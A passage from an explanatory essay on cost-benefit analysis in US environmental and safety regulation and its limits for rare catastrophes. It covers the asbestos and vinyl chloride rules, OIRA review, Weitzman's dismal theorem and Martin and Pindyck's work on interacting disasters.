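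Sunstein reported that the EPA estimated the Montreal Protocol's benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. The benefits would still have exceeded the costs if they had been a hundredth as large. It is hard to say how much the analysis mattered, because scientists had recently discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica and manufacturers were already working on substitutes. Ackerman and colleagues count ozone among the cases in which the EPA put a dollar value on some benefits but decided on other grounds.

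Congress told the EPA to estimate the effects of the Clean Air Act as a whole, and the agency published three studies. The first looked back at the Act's first 20 years, and the others estimated the effects of the amendments Congress passed in 1990:

| Study | Covers | Benefits (range) | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1970 to 1990 | $22 trillion ($5.6 trillion to $49 trillion) | $0.5 trillion |
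| 1999 | The year 2010 | $110 billion ($26 billion to $270 billion) | $27 billion |
| 2011 | The year 2020 | $2 trillion ($250 billion to $5.7 trillion) | $65 billion |

Most of the benefits come from fewer deaths caused by fine particles, so the totals depend on the estimated risk from particles and the dollar value placed on each life saved. The 1999 study predicted that the amendments would prevent 23,000 deaths in 2010. The 2011 study estimated 160,000 for the same year, partly because it used newer evidence on particles and counted more rules.

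The 1997 study also assumes that, without the Act, pollution controls would have stayed as they were in 1970 while the economy grew. States, cities and companies would probably have cleaned up some of the air anyway, so the study probably overstates the Act's benefits. The error would have to be very large to reverse the result, since even the low estimate of benefits is about ten times the costs. But a favourable total doesn't show that every rule was worthwhile. If ten rules cost $1 billion each, and nine of them bring $10 billion each in benefits while the tenth brings none, the programme still returns $9 for every dollar spent.

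White House totals have the same weakness. OMB's *Costs and benefits of Federal regulations* put the yearly benefits of major rules from the decade to September 2002 at $135 billion to $218 billion, and the costs at $38 billion to $44 billion. A year later the midpoint of the benefits range was more than a third lower, even though the air was no dirtier. This was mostly because the acid rain programme, with benefits of about $80 billion a year, had become too old for the ten-year window.

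### The asbestos ban

In 1989 the EPA ordered companies to phase out most products containing asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. It expected the ban to prevent about 200 deaths over 13 years and to cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $4 million per death prevented. At the time, the EPA's guidelines allowed values from $400,000 to $7 million for preventing a death.

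The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in 1991. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that the judges ruled the agency had not shown it had met this requirement. The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, but had not calculated the costs and benefits of the measures in between.

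The judges also looked at each product separately. By the EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would prevent three deaths at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each, far above the average for the whole ban. Most of the lives saved would come from banning asbestos brakes, and the judges faulted the EPA for not studying whether substitute brakes would cause more crashes.

These economic objections were reasonable and could have led to a narrower ban that left out the pipe. Instead the EPA gave up, and for more than 25 years it didn't use the law to ban another chemical already on the market. Under the court's reading, the EPA had to analyse each milder option before it could impose a stricter one, so a company could keep selling asbestos if it found an option the EPA had missed.

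Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016 and told the EPA to ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still used, including in brakes, gaskets and equipment for making chlorine. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025), the EPA said in June 2025 that it would spend about 30 months reconsidering the ban, which stayed enforceable in the meantime. The agency dropped that plan a month later.

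Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026) reports that Olin, one of the few companies still using asbestos to make chlorine, withdrew its lawsuit against the EPA's asbestos ban in May 2026 and asked for two more years to comply. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the remaining challenges. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) explains that the challengers had not proved they had a right to sue. They included trade associations, which thought the ban too strict, and unions and health groups, which thought it too weak. The ban remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful.

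Similar bans may be harder to defend. In September 2026 another panel of the same court threw out the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride. The panel said the agency must consider benefits, economic consequences and feasible alternatives, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026).

### Would earlier protections have passed?

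Ackerman and colleagues examine three decisions and argue that if the government had required rules to pass a cost-benefit test in the 1960s and 1970s, it would have rejected protections that now look like obvious successes. In *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the economist Alan Carlin (2005) disputes their account of all three, though he had a stake in the argument because he co-wrote one of the analyses they attack.

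That analysis concerned two dams the government wanted to build on the Colorado River near Grand Canyon National Park. The Bureau of Reclamation calculated that the dams would produce electricity for about half the cost of fossil-fuel plants. Carlin and William Hoehn, at the RAND Corporation, compared the dams with nuclear plants instead and found that the dams would be slightly more expensive. Opponents used this result in Congress, and the dams were defeated in 1967. Nuclear power later cost about four times what RAND had expected.

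Ackerman and colleagues accept that the RAND analysis helped to save the canyon, but they say it was right for the wrong reasons, because the same method would have endorsed the dams with the better information about nuclear costs available a few years later. Carlin replies that analysts have to use the prices of their time, and that manufacturers were then offering complete nuclear plants at fixed prices. The more serious fault is that the Bureau and RAND both assigned almost no value to the canyon itself, so the result depended on the price of electricity.

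The second case is the 1973 limit on lead. The EPA had no estimate of the benefits then, because the main studies of children's blood lead and intelligence came later. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the limit would have failed a cost-benefit test. Carlin replies that analysts could have assumed a plausible benefit or described it in words.

Break-even analysis supports Carlin. The EPA expected the limit to cost less than 0.1 cent a gallon. Americans bought about 100 billion gallons a year and had about 20 million children under six:

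100 billion gallons × $0.001 = $100 million a year

$100 million ÷ 20 million children = $5 a child each year

Officials in 1973 could easily have decided that less lead in a child's blood was worth $5 a year. The limit would have failed only if the government had refused to count benefits without a measured effect.

The third case, vinyl chloride, is much stronger for the critics. Factories use this gas to make PVC plastic. In 1974, after a manufacturer reported that workers had died of a rare liver cancer, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, set a limit of 1 part per million in factory air. It knew of 13 such deaths and had no estimate of how many more to expect. Ackerman and colleagues put the cost that officials would have predicted at about $200 million a year. A study in 1978 found that companies were actually spending about $20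 million. The number of deaths the rule had to prevent each year to break even depends on which cost an analyst uses:

| Value of preventing a death, in 1974 dollars | At $200 million a year | At $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.81 million (the EPA's value from the 1990s, adjusted for inflation) | 110 | 11 |
| $1 million (the same, discounted at 3% for 20 years) | 200 | 20 |
| $200,000 (a government value from the 1970s) | 1,000 | 100 |

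Only about 7,000 people worked in the affected factories, so an honest analyst in 1974 would probably have advised against the rule. Carlin objects that the critics spread the cost of new equipment over ten years at 12% interest while discounting deaths at a lower rate. He is right that the rates should match, but using 3% for both only lowers the yearly cost of $1 billion of equipment from $177 million to $117 million. The rule would still have had to prevent more than a hundred deaths a year to justify its cost.

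Researchers later counted 99 cases of the liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused between 1974 and 1982, about 11 a year. If the rule prevented as many each year afterward, the benefit from preventing that cancer alone roughly equaled the rule's cost, using the lower cost and the highest value in the table. Evidence has since linked the gas to other cancers. Officials who acted on the warning signs therefore made a better decision than the available figures would have supported.

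Ackerman and colleagues add that the Clean Air Act would have failed a cost-benefit test in 1970, when nobody knew how deadly fine particles were. They are probably right, because the best estimate then available, by the economists Lester Lave and Eugene Seskin, was that halving urban air pollution would save about $2 billion a year in medical bills and lost earnings. The Act would soon cost more than that.

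These cases show that a strict cost-benefit test can block a good rule when scientists haven't yet measured the harm. They can't show how often that happens, because the critics chose decisions that turned out well. Carlin asks how officials without 30 years of hindsight should tell a good precaution from a wasteful one. He would let them adopt a rule that fails the test if they know they are taking a leap of faith. American law usually allows this, so the critics' argument applies more to requiring rules to pass the test than to calculating costs and benefits.

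### The price tags on saved lives

In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at OMB, published a table of federal rules and their cost per life saved. The table helped persuade many people that the government spends absurd sums on small risks. *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, a copy of the table, starts with a 1967 rule on car steering columns that saved 1,300 lives a year for $100,000 each. At the other end, a workplace limit on formaldehyde cost $72 billion per life saved. The cheap rules included an EPA limit on chemicals that form when chlorine disinfects drinking water, which cost $300,000 per life saved, the same as a rule on seat belts.

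In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), Heinzerling traced Morrall's numbers to their sources. Several of the most expensive rules, including the formaldehyde limit, were proposals that the agencies hadn't adopted in that form, so they were poor evidence of what the government was spending. Morrall had also replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones of his own and discounted future lives at 10% a year.

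The discounting affects cancer rules most. Suppose two rules each cost $5 million, and one prevents a fatal fall this year while the other prevents a fatal cancer 20 years from now. At a 10% discount rate, the cancer death counts as 0.15 of a death today, so the second rule appears to cost $34 million per life saved. A reader who sees only the table will think the cancer rule is about seven times as wasteful.

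In a 1996 study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures, including medical treatments. Americans spent about $21 billion a year on these measures, which prevented about 57,000 deaths. Tengs and Graham calculated that spending the same money on the cheapest ways of saving lives could prevent about 60,000 more deaths, a difference Graham called "statistical murder".

Heinzerling argues in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions* that people wrongly read this as proof that federal regulation kills 60,000 Americans a year. Agencies had never implemented most of the environmental measures in the study, so cancelling them would save no money. The money also isn't in one budget. If the EPA stopped requiring filters, the factory's owners would keep the $500 million, and no hospital would receive it.

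Morrall answered part of this criticism in 2003 with a new table of 76 final rules. The cost per life saved still varied enormously, and it was still lower for rules against accidents than for rules against cancer. He was right that agencies spend very different amounts to prevent a death, but single entries can be close to meaningless. For example, one official estimate of the cost of a rule on disinfecting drinking water ranged from less than zero to infinity per year of life saved.

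The tables are a good reason to look for cheap ways of saving lives that governments have overlooked, but not to cut protection against pollution. Cancer rules look expensive partly because of the discount rate, and the tables don't show where the money saved by cutting protection would go.

### Predicted costs and actual costs

Vinyl chloride was an extreme case, but analysts often overestimate the cost of rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with results for 25 rules on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

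Many cost forecasts were too high because the rule cut less pollution than expected, so the forecast benefits were too high as well. Overestimated costs therefore don't mean that the rules were better bargains than analysts thought. If a fifth of the factories in the filter example close before the rule begins, the rule's cost falls from $500 million to $400 million, and its benefit falls from $1 billion to $800 million.

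The cost per ton of pollution removed is the more useful comparison. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of that cost were too low about as often as too high. But they were consistently too high for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies find cheaper methods.

Forecasts of benefits are no more reliable than forecasts of costs. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* summarises reviews by Resources for the Future of 22 regulatory requirements. The reviews found that agencies had overestimated the benefits of 10 by at least 25%, underestimated those of 6 and been about right on the other 6. OMB reviewed 47 rules in 2005 and concluded that agencies had overstated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they had understated it. Frank Ackerman disputes this and argues that most of the research still finds exaggerated costs.

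The mercury rule shows that a forecast can be wrong about both costs and benefits. The EPA later decided that it had overestimated the rule's cost in 2011, probably by billions of dollars. Natural gas had become cheap and many coal plants had closed. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that such changes also make the benefits uncertain, since some of the benefits would have occurred without the rule.

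A few dozen follow-up studies can't show whether thousands of analyses are biased for or against protection, especially since researchers don't choose which rules to study at random. The studies do suggest that a forecast can easily be wrong by a quarter. An error of that size wouldn't have changed the decision on leaded gasoline, but it could have reversed the one on arsenic in drinking water, where the costs and benefits were nearly equal.

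### What OIRA changes and delays

In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock (2008) found that economic analysis had improved some individual rules, but they saw little evidence of a large overall effect. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the rules that agencies would have written without economic analysis. An agency that expects OIRA to object may weaken or drop a draft before anyone outside the agency sees it.

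Researchers can observe what happens once a draft rule reaches OIRA. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, studied 85 rules that OIRA had returned or changed, or that agencies had withdrawn, in the year to June 2002. It found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. Rena Steinzor and colleagues (2011), at the Center for Progressive Reform, found that OIRA changed 84% of the EPA rules it reviewed over a decade and 65% of other agencies' rules. They also found that about two-thirds of the people at OIRA's meetings with outsiders represented industry. The 84% includes changes to wording as well as substance, so it is a better measure of how often OIRA intervenes than of how much protection it removes.

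OIRA's reputation for weakening rules goes back to its early years. Farber reviews a book that describes OIRA under Reagan and George H. W. Bush as "the place good regulations went to die". Under Bush, OIRA objected to a workplace-safety rule because it calculated that the rule would cause eight to fourteen more deaths a year than it prevented. The Heritage Foundation's *Can We Save Even More Lives?*, which approves of the argument, explains OIRA's reasoning that regulation reduces employment and wages, that poorer people die younger, and that statistical studies suggested one extra death for every $7.5 million of regulatory cost.

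At that rate, the filter rule's $500 million cost would cause about 67 deaths, so the rule would save a net 33 lives instead of 100. The idea is sensible because people spend some of their income on staying healthy. But illness also makes people poor, so the link between income and death exaggerates the effect of losing money. Money that a company spends on filters also becomes someone else's wages.

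Delaying a rule can matter as much as changing it. Curtis Copeland (2013) found that OIRA's reviews took about 50 days on average from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Agency officials told him that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules before the 2012 election. OIRA, which checks agencies' cost-benefit analyses, held a draft rule on silica, a dust that damages workers' lungs, for two and a half years, from February 2011 until August 2013. OSHA expected the rule to prevent nearly 700 deaths a year, with benefits several times its costs.

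### A ledger without benefits

Since 2025, agencies have also had to fit their rules into the running account under Executive Order 14192, Trump's ten-for-one repeal order, which sets costs against savings and leaves out benefits. Consider the filter rule beside a wasteful rule with the same cost:

| $ million a year | Filter rule | Wasteful rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 500 | 500 |
| Benefit | 1,000 | 100 |
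| Ledger's entry for repeal | saves 500 | saves 500 |
| Net effect of repeal | loses 500 | gains 400 |

A full cost-benefit analysis would support keeping the filter rule and repealing the wasteful one. An agency that considered only costs would have no reason to prefer repealing either, and might well repeal the filter rule if the factory owners lobbied harder.

OIRA treats every rule as permanent unless an agency gives a good reason not to, so that an agency can't use a single year's savings to offset a cost that continues forever. A one-year delay that saves $200 million counts as savings of only $14 million a year. OIRA counts any final action that lowers costs, even shortening a form, but generally counts new requirements only if they are significant. It says that significant rules impose most of the measurable costs, and that it wants agencies to remove small burdens too.

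A limit on total costs has some merit because agencies seldom review old rules, and a budget gives them a reason to look for those that no longer do any good. OIRA also points out that the budget's cost accounting serves a different purpose from the cost-benefit analysis that agencies must still produce for each rule. But that analysis is a safeguard only if it includes benefits, and the EPA has stopped estimating the benefits of reducing fine particles.

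In the filter example, the harm is neglected because the analysis counts costs but not benefits. Counting benefits would correct this for harms that researchers have measured, such as deaths from fine particles. It would have done much less for the vinyl chloride workers in 1974, when the analysis would have weighed 13 known deaths against a cost of $200 million a year.

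## Why rare catastrophes strain expected-value calculation

OSHA could count 13 deaths when it regulated vinyl chloride, but there are no deaths to count for a pandemic that kills a billion people or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Estimates of their probability may have no past cases to draw on. The possible loss may also be so large that the expected value has no limit, and preventing one catastrophe can change the value of preventing another.

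### A probability with no record behind it

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk on every spin of the wheel, but a government planning for a disaster that has never happened faces uncertainty, because it has no past frequency from which to estimate the odds.

A government can learn little about how likely a disaster is from the fact that it hasn't happened. A disaster with a 3% chance of happening each year would still have about a 5% chance of not happening for a century. A hundred years without one therefore can't rule out a yearly chance of 3%, and is also consistent with a chance of 1 in a million. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $300 billion a year at the higher chance and $10 million a year at the lower one.

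It is easier to estimate the probability of some catastrophes than of others. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, points out that astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from orbits and past collisions. For extreme warming, he had only a rough summary of 22 studies of how far temperatures would rise if carbon dioxide doubled. He took them to imply a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for gases that thawing soils would release, he raised these thresholds to 10°C and 20°C, while calling the figures "wildly uncertain".

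Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the studies. A small study has a high upper limit because it contains little data, so averaging that limit with a much larger study's gives a figure far above what the combined data support. Research has since narrowed the range, showing that uncertainty about a catastrophe can shrink even if the catastrophe never happens. In 2021 the UN's climate panel put the chance of more than 5°C of warming at about 5%, excluding the slow releases from soils.

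The best reply to the lack of frequency data is that officials act on some probability whether or not they state it. Richard Posner, a federal judge who helped found the economic study of law, tried to apply the usual expected-value method on this basis in *Catastrophe* (2004). He priced human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure that comes to less than $100,000 for each person then alive. At that price, a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of extinction has an expected cost of $60 million a year, enough to count against a scientific experiment. One of his cases was a particle accelerator on Long Island. A few people feared it might create a form of matter that would consume the planet, though physicists had examined and dismissed the idea.

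Where Posner had no probability, he worked backwards from spending, much as in break-even analysis. Suppose a government spends $6 million a year to remove some threat of extinction:

$6 million ÷ $600 trillion = 1 in 100 million

If spending would remove a threat entirely, a government that refuses to spend more is acting as if the yearly chance of catastrophe is no higher than some figure, such as 1 in 100 million. Scientists who can't estimate the chance may still be able to say that this figure is much too low. But inferring the chance from spending is misleading when money can't remove most of the threat, because a government may spend little on a likely disaster that it has no way to prevent.

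### When the expected loss has no limit

Suppose that losses grow tenfold at each step. What happens to the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls:

| Loss | Yearly chance, falling fivefold | Expected loss | Yearly chance, falling twentyfold | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 50 | $200 million | 1 in 200 | $50 million |
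| $100 billion | 1 in 250 | $400 million | 1 in 4,000 | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,250 | $800 million | 1 in 80,000 | $12.5 million |

If the probability falls twentyfold each time the loss grows tenfold, each step adds half as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total never exceeds $200 million. An analyst who stops at losses of $1 trillion has counted 94% of that total. If the probability falls only fivefold, each step adds twice as much as the last, and the total grows without limit.

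Both distributions have fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as their size increases. A fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the probabilities fall too slowly to offset the growing losses.

No real loss can exceed everything people have, so the fivefold series must stop somewhere. The expected loss is $6.3 billion a year if the series stops at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and $12.7 billion a year if it stops at $1,000 trillion. Both totals are finite, but about half of each comes from the single worst outcome, which analysts know least about.

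Weitzman argued that this problem is hard to escape when people have to learn the odds from experience. He called his result the dismal theorem. It assumes that:

- an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero;
- people don't know how widely future consumption could vary, and have only a finite number of observations from which to learn it;
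- nothing they knew beforehand firmly excludes a very wide spread;
- nothing puts a floor under how far consumption could fall.

Under these assumptions, the amount of consumption people should give up today to be sure of one extra unit in the future is infinite.

To see why, let y be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's level set at zero. If analysts knew how widely y varies, they could use a bell curve, on which extreme falls quickly become too rare to matter. Because they have to estimate the spread, they must average over many bell curves, some of them very wide, and the average has a fatter tail than a bell curve. Far out in that tail,

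value of an extra dollar is proportional to e^(−ηy)

probability is proportional to |y|^−(n+k)

where η, as in the Ramsey rule, measures how quickly a dollar loses value as people get richer, n is the number of observations and k is the strength of earlier knowledge. As consumption falls, the value of a dollar eventually rises faster than the probability declines, however large n is.

More data moves that point to a lower level of consumption. With an η of 2, the product starts to rise once consumption falls below roughly 0.7% of today's level if n + k is 10, and below about one 70-billionth if n + k is 50. Nobody could live on that little, so the infinity comes from outcomes in which no one is alive.

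Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption, below which everybody dies. He set the floor using a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. Suppose η is 2 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. In his model, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove it depends on that figure:

| Value of survival, as a multiple of each person's consumption | Most worth paying |
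|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life are about 100 times consumption. Weitzman thought the figure for civilisation should be much higher, and he gave the result for 1,000 himself. The other rows use the same formula.

Pindyck, an economist at MIT, replied in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense to let the value of an extra dollar rise without limit. If that value is capped at any level, the amount people should be willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe is finite, even if the tail is fat. He added that a thin-tailed danger can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because fairly likely moderate disasters can outweigh a very unlikely extreme one.

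Pindyck is right that a society need not spend nearly everything it has on prevention just because a risk has fat tails. But Weitzman had already answered that a cap makes the result finite but dependent on where the cap is set, which nobody knows how to decide. In the table, raising the value of survival from 100 to 1,000 increases the payment from a third of consumption to five-sixths.

Nordhaus disputed the theorem's assumptions and its relevance to policy. He imagined a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss from zero consumption were infinite, people should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. No society would do this. He also noted that the theorem leaves out policy. If no spending could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much to spend, however large the expected loss.

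Nordhaus tested whether real disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem by collecting falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, with declines of more than 50% in about 1.1% of cases. But frequency dropped quickly enough with size that the theorem would hold only if η were about 4 or more, which he considered higher than people normally show.

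The evidence from sixty years of national slumps is weaker than it looks. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that economists in finance and macroeconomics use values for risk aversion from 2 to 5, and sometimes higher. The tail was also fatter for the largest slumps, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. A ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but neither would be possible if the whole world were ruined. National slumps also can't show how likely an unprecedented global disaster is, which was Weitzman's original point.

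Weitzman and Nordhaus were closer in their views than their argument suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to his basic ideas about fat tails than to the technicalities. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case where Weitzman's theorem clearly applied, but that analysts should keep looking, and he listed "robotic enslavement" among the possible cases. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks they disagreed more about which possibilities a government should consider than about the evidence.

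Nordhaus offers a practical test of whether that disagreement matters for a particular decision. Suppose engineers decide how far to build from an earthquake fault by planning for the worst quake in 100 years, and settle on 100 metres. They should then repeat the calculation for the worst quake in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the tail doesn't matter much. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the answer depends on where they stop, and they should say so. Analysts can vary the cap in the same way. If a cheap precaution passes at every cap they try, they don't need to resolve the disagreement.

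### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Cost-benefit analysis usually assumes a project is too small to change how rich a society is. This assumption can fail for efforts to prevent a global catastrophe, because both the disaster and its prevention may greatly reduce what people consume.

Martin and Pindyck give a simple example. Consumption is 1 today, and two disasters are certain to strike later. Each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Wellbeing at each date is −1 divided by consumption, which corresponds to an η of 2, and there is no discounting:

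| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

In this example, preventing a disaster costs 35% of consumption. If only one disaster threatened, people would give up at most 33% to prevent it, so prevention wouldn't be worth the cost. The threat of a second disaster raises that maximum to 40%, because people expect to be poorer and the first disaster would therefore hurt them more. Preventing either disaster then passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

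Preventing both disasters is worth only 60% of consumption, not 80%. Once people have paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs, so the best choice is to prevent one disaster and accept the other.

Nor can a government simply start with the best project and work down a list. Suppose preventing one catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing each of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. With an η of 2, Martin and Pindyck convert each worth w and each cost τ as follows:

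B = 1/(1 − w) − 1

K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1

The best set of projects has the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K) terms), where B is a project's benefit and K is its cost. Preventing only the first catastrophe scores 1.33, more than preventing either of the other two alone. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the two smaller ones scores 1.41, because the formula adds the benefits and multiplies the cost terms.

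Martin and Pindyck then applied their rule to seven catastrophes, using what they stress are rough numbers. They counted deaths by treating the loss of 1% of the population as equivalent to a 5% fall in consumption:

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Average loss | Cost to prevent | Worth, if η is 2 | Prevent if η is 2? | Prevent if η is 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly virus | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | Yes |
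| Climate | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | No |

All seven projects pass the ordinary test at both values of η, but doing all of them is never best. A higher η favours preventing the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but severe, over preventing more frequent, milder disasters.

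The paper's figures suggest that using the ordinary test is a less serious mistake than this implies. If η is 2, preventing the best five catastrophes is worth as much as a permanent 29% rise in consumption, and preventing all seven is worth 27%. If η is 4, preventing the best four is worth 51%, and preventing all seven is worth 48%. Preventing all seven instead of only the best set would waste hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide, but preventing none would be far worse.

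The model also works only if the tails aren't too fat. If η were 5, the expected loss from the climate catastrophe would be infinite and the rule could not rank the projects. Martin and Pindyck therefore account for the interaction between catastrophes by assuming that the tails are thin enough to avoid the infinite expected losses that worried Weitzman.

Choosing among seven projects to avert catastrophes means comparing 128 combinations, and omitting a major catastrophe can change which of the others are worth averting. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) acknowledges that a full accounting might be prohibitively difficult, but governments rarely need one. A $500 million telescope for spotting asteroids, one of its examples, costs less than a thousandth of 1% of world output. For a few projects of that size, the ordinary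 cost-benefit test is almost exactly right. Interactions between projects matter when the projects are large in total. If many identical projects each cost 1.5% of consumption and are each worth 2%, a society with a relative risk aversion (η) of 2 should stop after 17.

### Rules that don't depend on expected value

Some philosophers and lawyers would use a different rule when nobody knows the odds. A good test for such a rule is a decision with a possible catastrophe on both sides, since a rule that only says "be careful" gives no answer there. Weitzman asked how the worst outcomes of warming compare with the worst outcomes of proposed remedies, one of which is to cool the planet deliberately. Suppose governments could do this by spraying reflective particles high into the air, and that the number of deaths would be:

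| | Expected outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Don't spray | 10 million | 1 billion, from extreme warming |
| Spray | 2 million | 800 million, from failed monsoons |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it favours spraying. It would still do so if the chance of failed monsoons were 1 in 10 and the chance of extreme warming 1 in 10,000, although spraying would then kill an expected 82 million people instead of 10 million. It would reject spraying if a new study raised the estimated toll from failed monsoons to 1.1 billion. Maximin needs no probabilities, but its choice depends entirely on guesses about the worst case.

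The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is often foolish. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he limits it to cases that meet three conditions adapted from John Rawls: decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which rules out disasters that are merely imaginable.

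Gardiner's conditions for using maximin fit a cheap precaution against a credible catastrophe very well, but they don't fit the spraying decision. Maximin guarantees only that no more than 800 million people will die, and everyone cares a great deal about doing better than that. His rule therefore avoids the bad choice that maximin would lead to here, but a government would still have to decide whether to spray.

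Sunstein has long criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible harm before they have proof of it. Because precautions can also be dangerous, he argues, such a principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Under it, regulators should at a minimum take a catastrophe's expected value seriously, even when the catastrophe is very unlikely. They may also pay for a margin of safety, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss, but they should consider what the margin costs and what dangers it creates.

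Applied to spraying, this principle tells governments to examine both catastrophes, and then mostly sends them back to comparing size and likelihood. They can do this without knowing either probability exactly. On the invented figures, spraying causes fewer expected deaths if

chance of failed monsoons < 1.24 × chance of extreme warming + 1 percentage point

Scientists who can't estimate the probability of either catastrophe may still be able to say whether failed monsoons are ten times more likely than catastrophic warming, or ten times less likely. A government that wanted extra protection against failed monsoons could then require a wider gap between the two probabilities before spraying, but it would have to explain why it needed more protection from that risk than from the warming.

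Rose-Ackerman (2016) argues in *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom* that no formula can settle choices about rare catastrophes. She wants experts to estimate costs, benefits and risks, and politicians to weigh them with help from the public. In her view, a single figure for net benefits hides disagreements about values, especially when a disaster would be large, sudden, irreversible and uncertain. She still considers cost-benefit analysis a valuable tool in many contexts.

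She is right that no calculation can show how large a margin of safety people should want, or who should pay for it. But public deliberation can bring back the errors that calculation was supposed to correct. People who neglect probability even when they know the odds would need help to weigh two disasters whose odds nobody knows. Her proposal works best if people see the estimates for both options side by side before they say what they want. In the spraying example, a government would also have to decide whose views to seek, because most people who depend on the monsoons might live in other countries.

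## How governments have used the method for floods, asteroids, pandemics and terrorism

Governments have had to plan for rare disasters despite the doubts about expected value. The Dutch used cost-benefit analysis to help decide how high to build their sea dikes. The United States greatly increased its counterterrorism spending after 2001 with little such analysis. For asteroids and pandemics, economists outside government have done most of the cost-benefit analysis.

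### Dutch dikes

On 1 February 1953 a storm pushed the North Sea over the dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. A government engineer, Johan van Veen, had warned that the dikes were too low, and his team had been planning since the 1930s to dam the sea inlets. But war and reconstruction took priority, according to *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2017). After the flood, the government quickly appointed a Delta Commission to prevent another.

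Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig, whose institute advised the Commission, proposed choosing the height at which the cost of building plus the expected loss from future floods is lowest.

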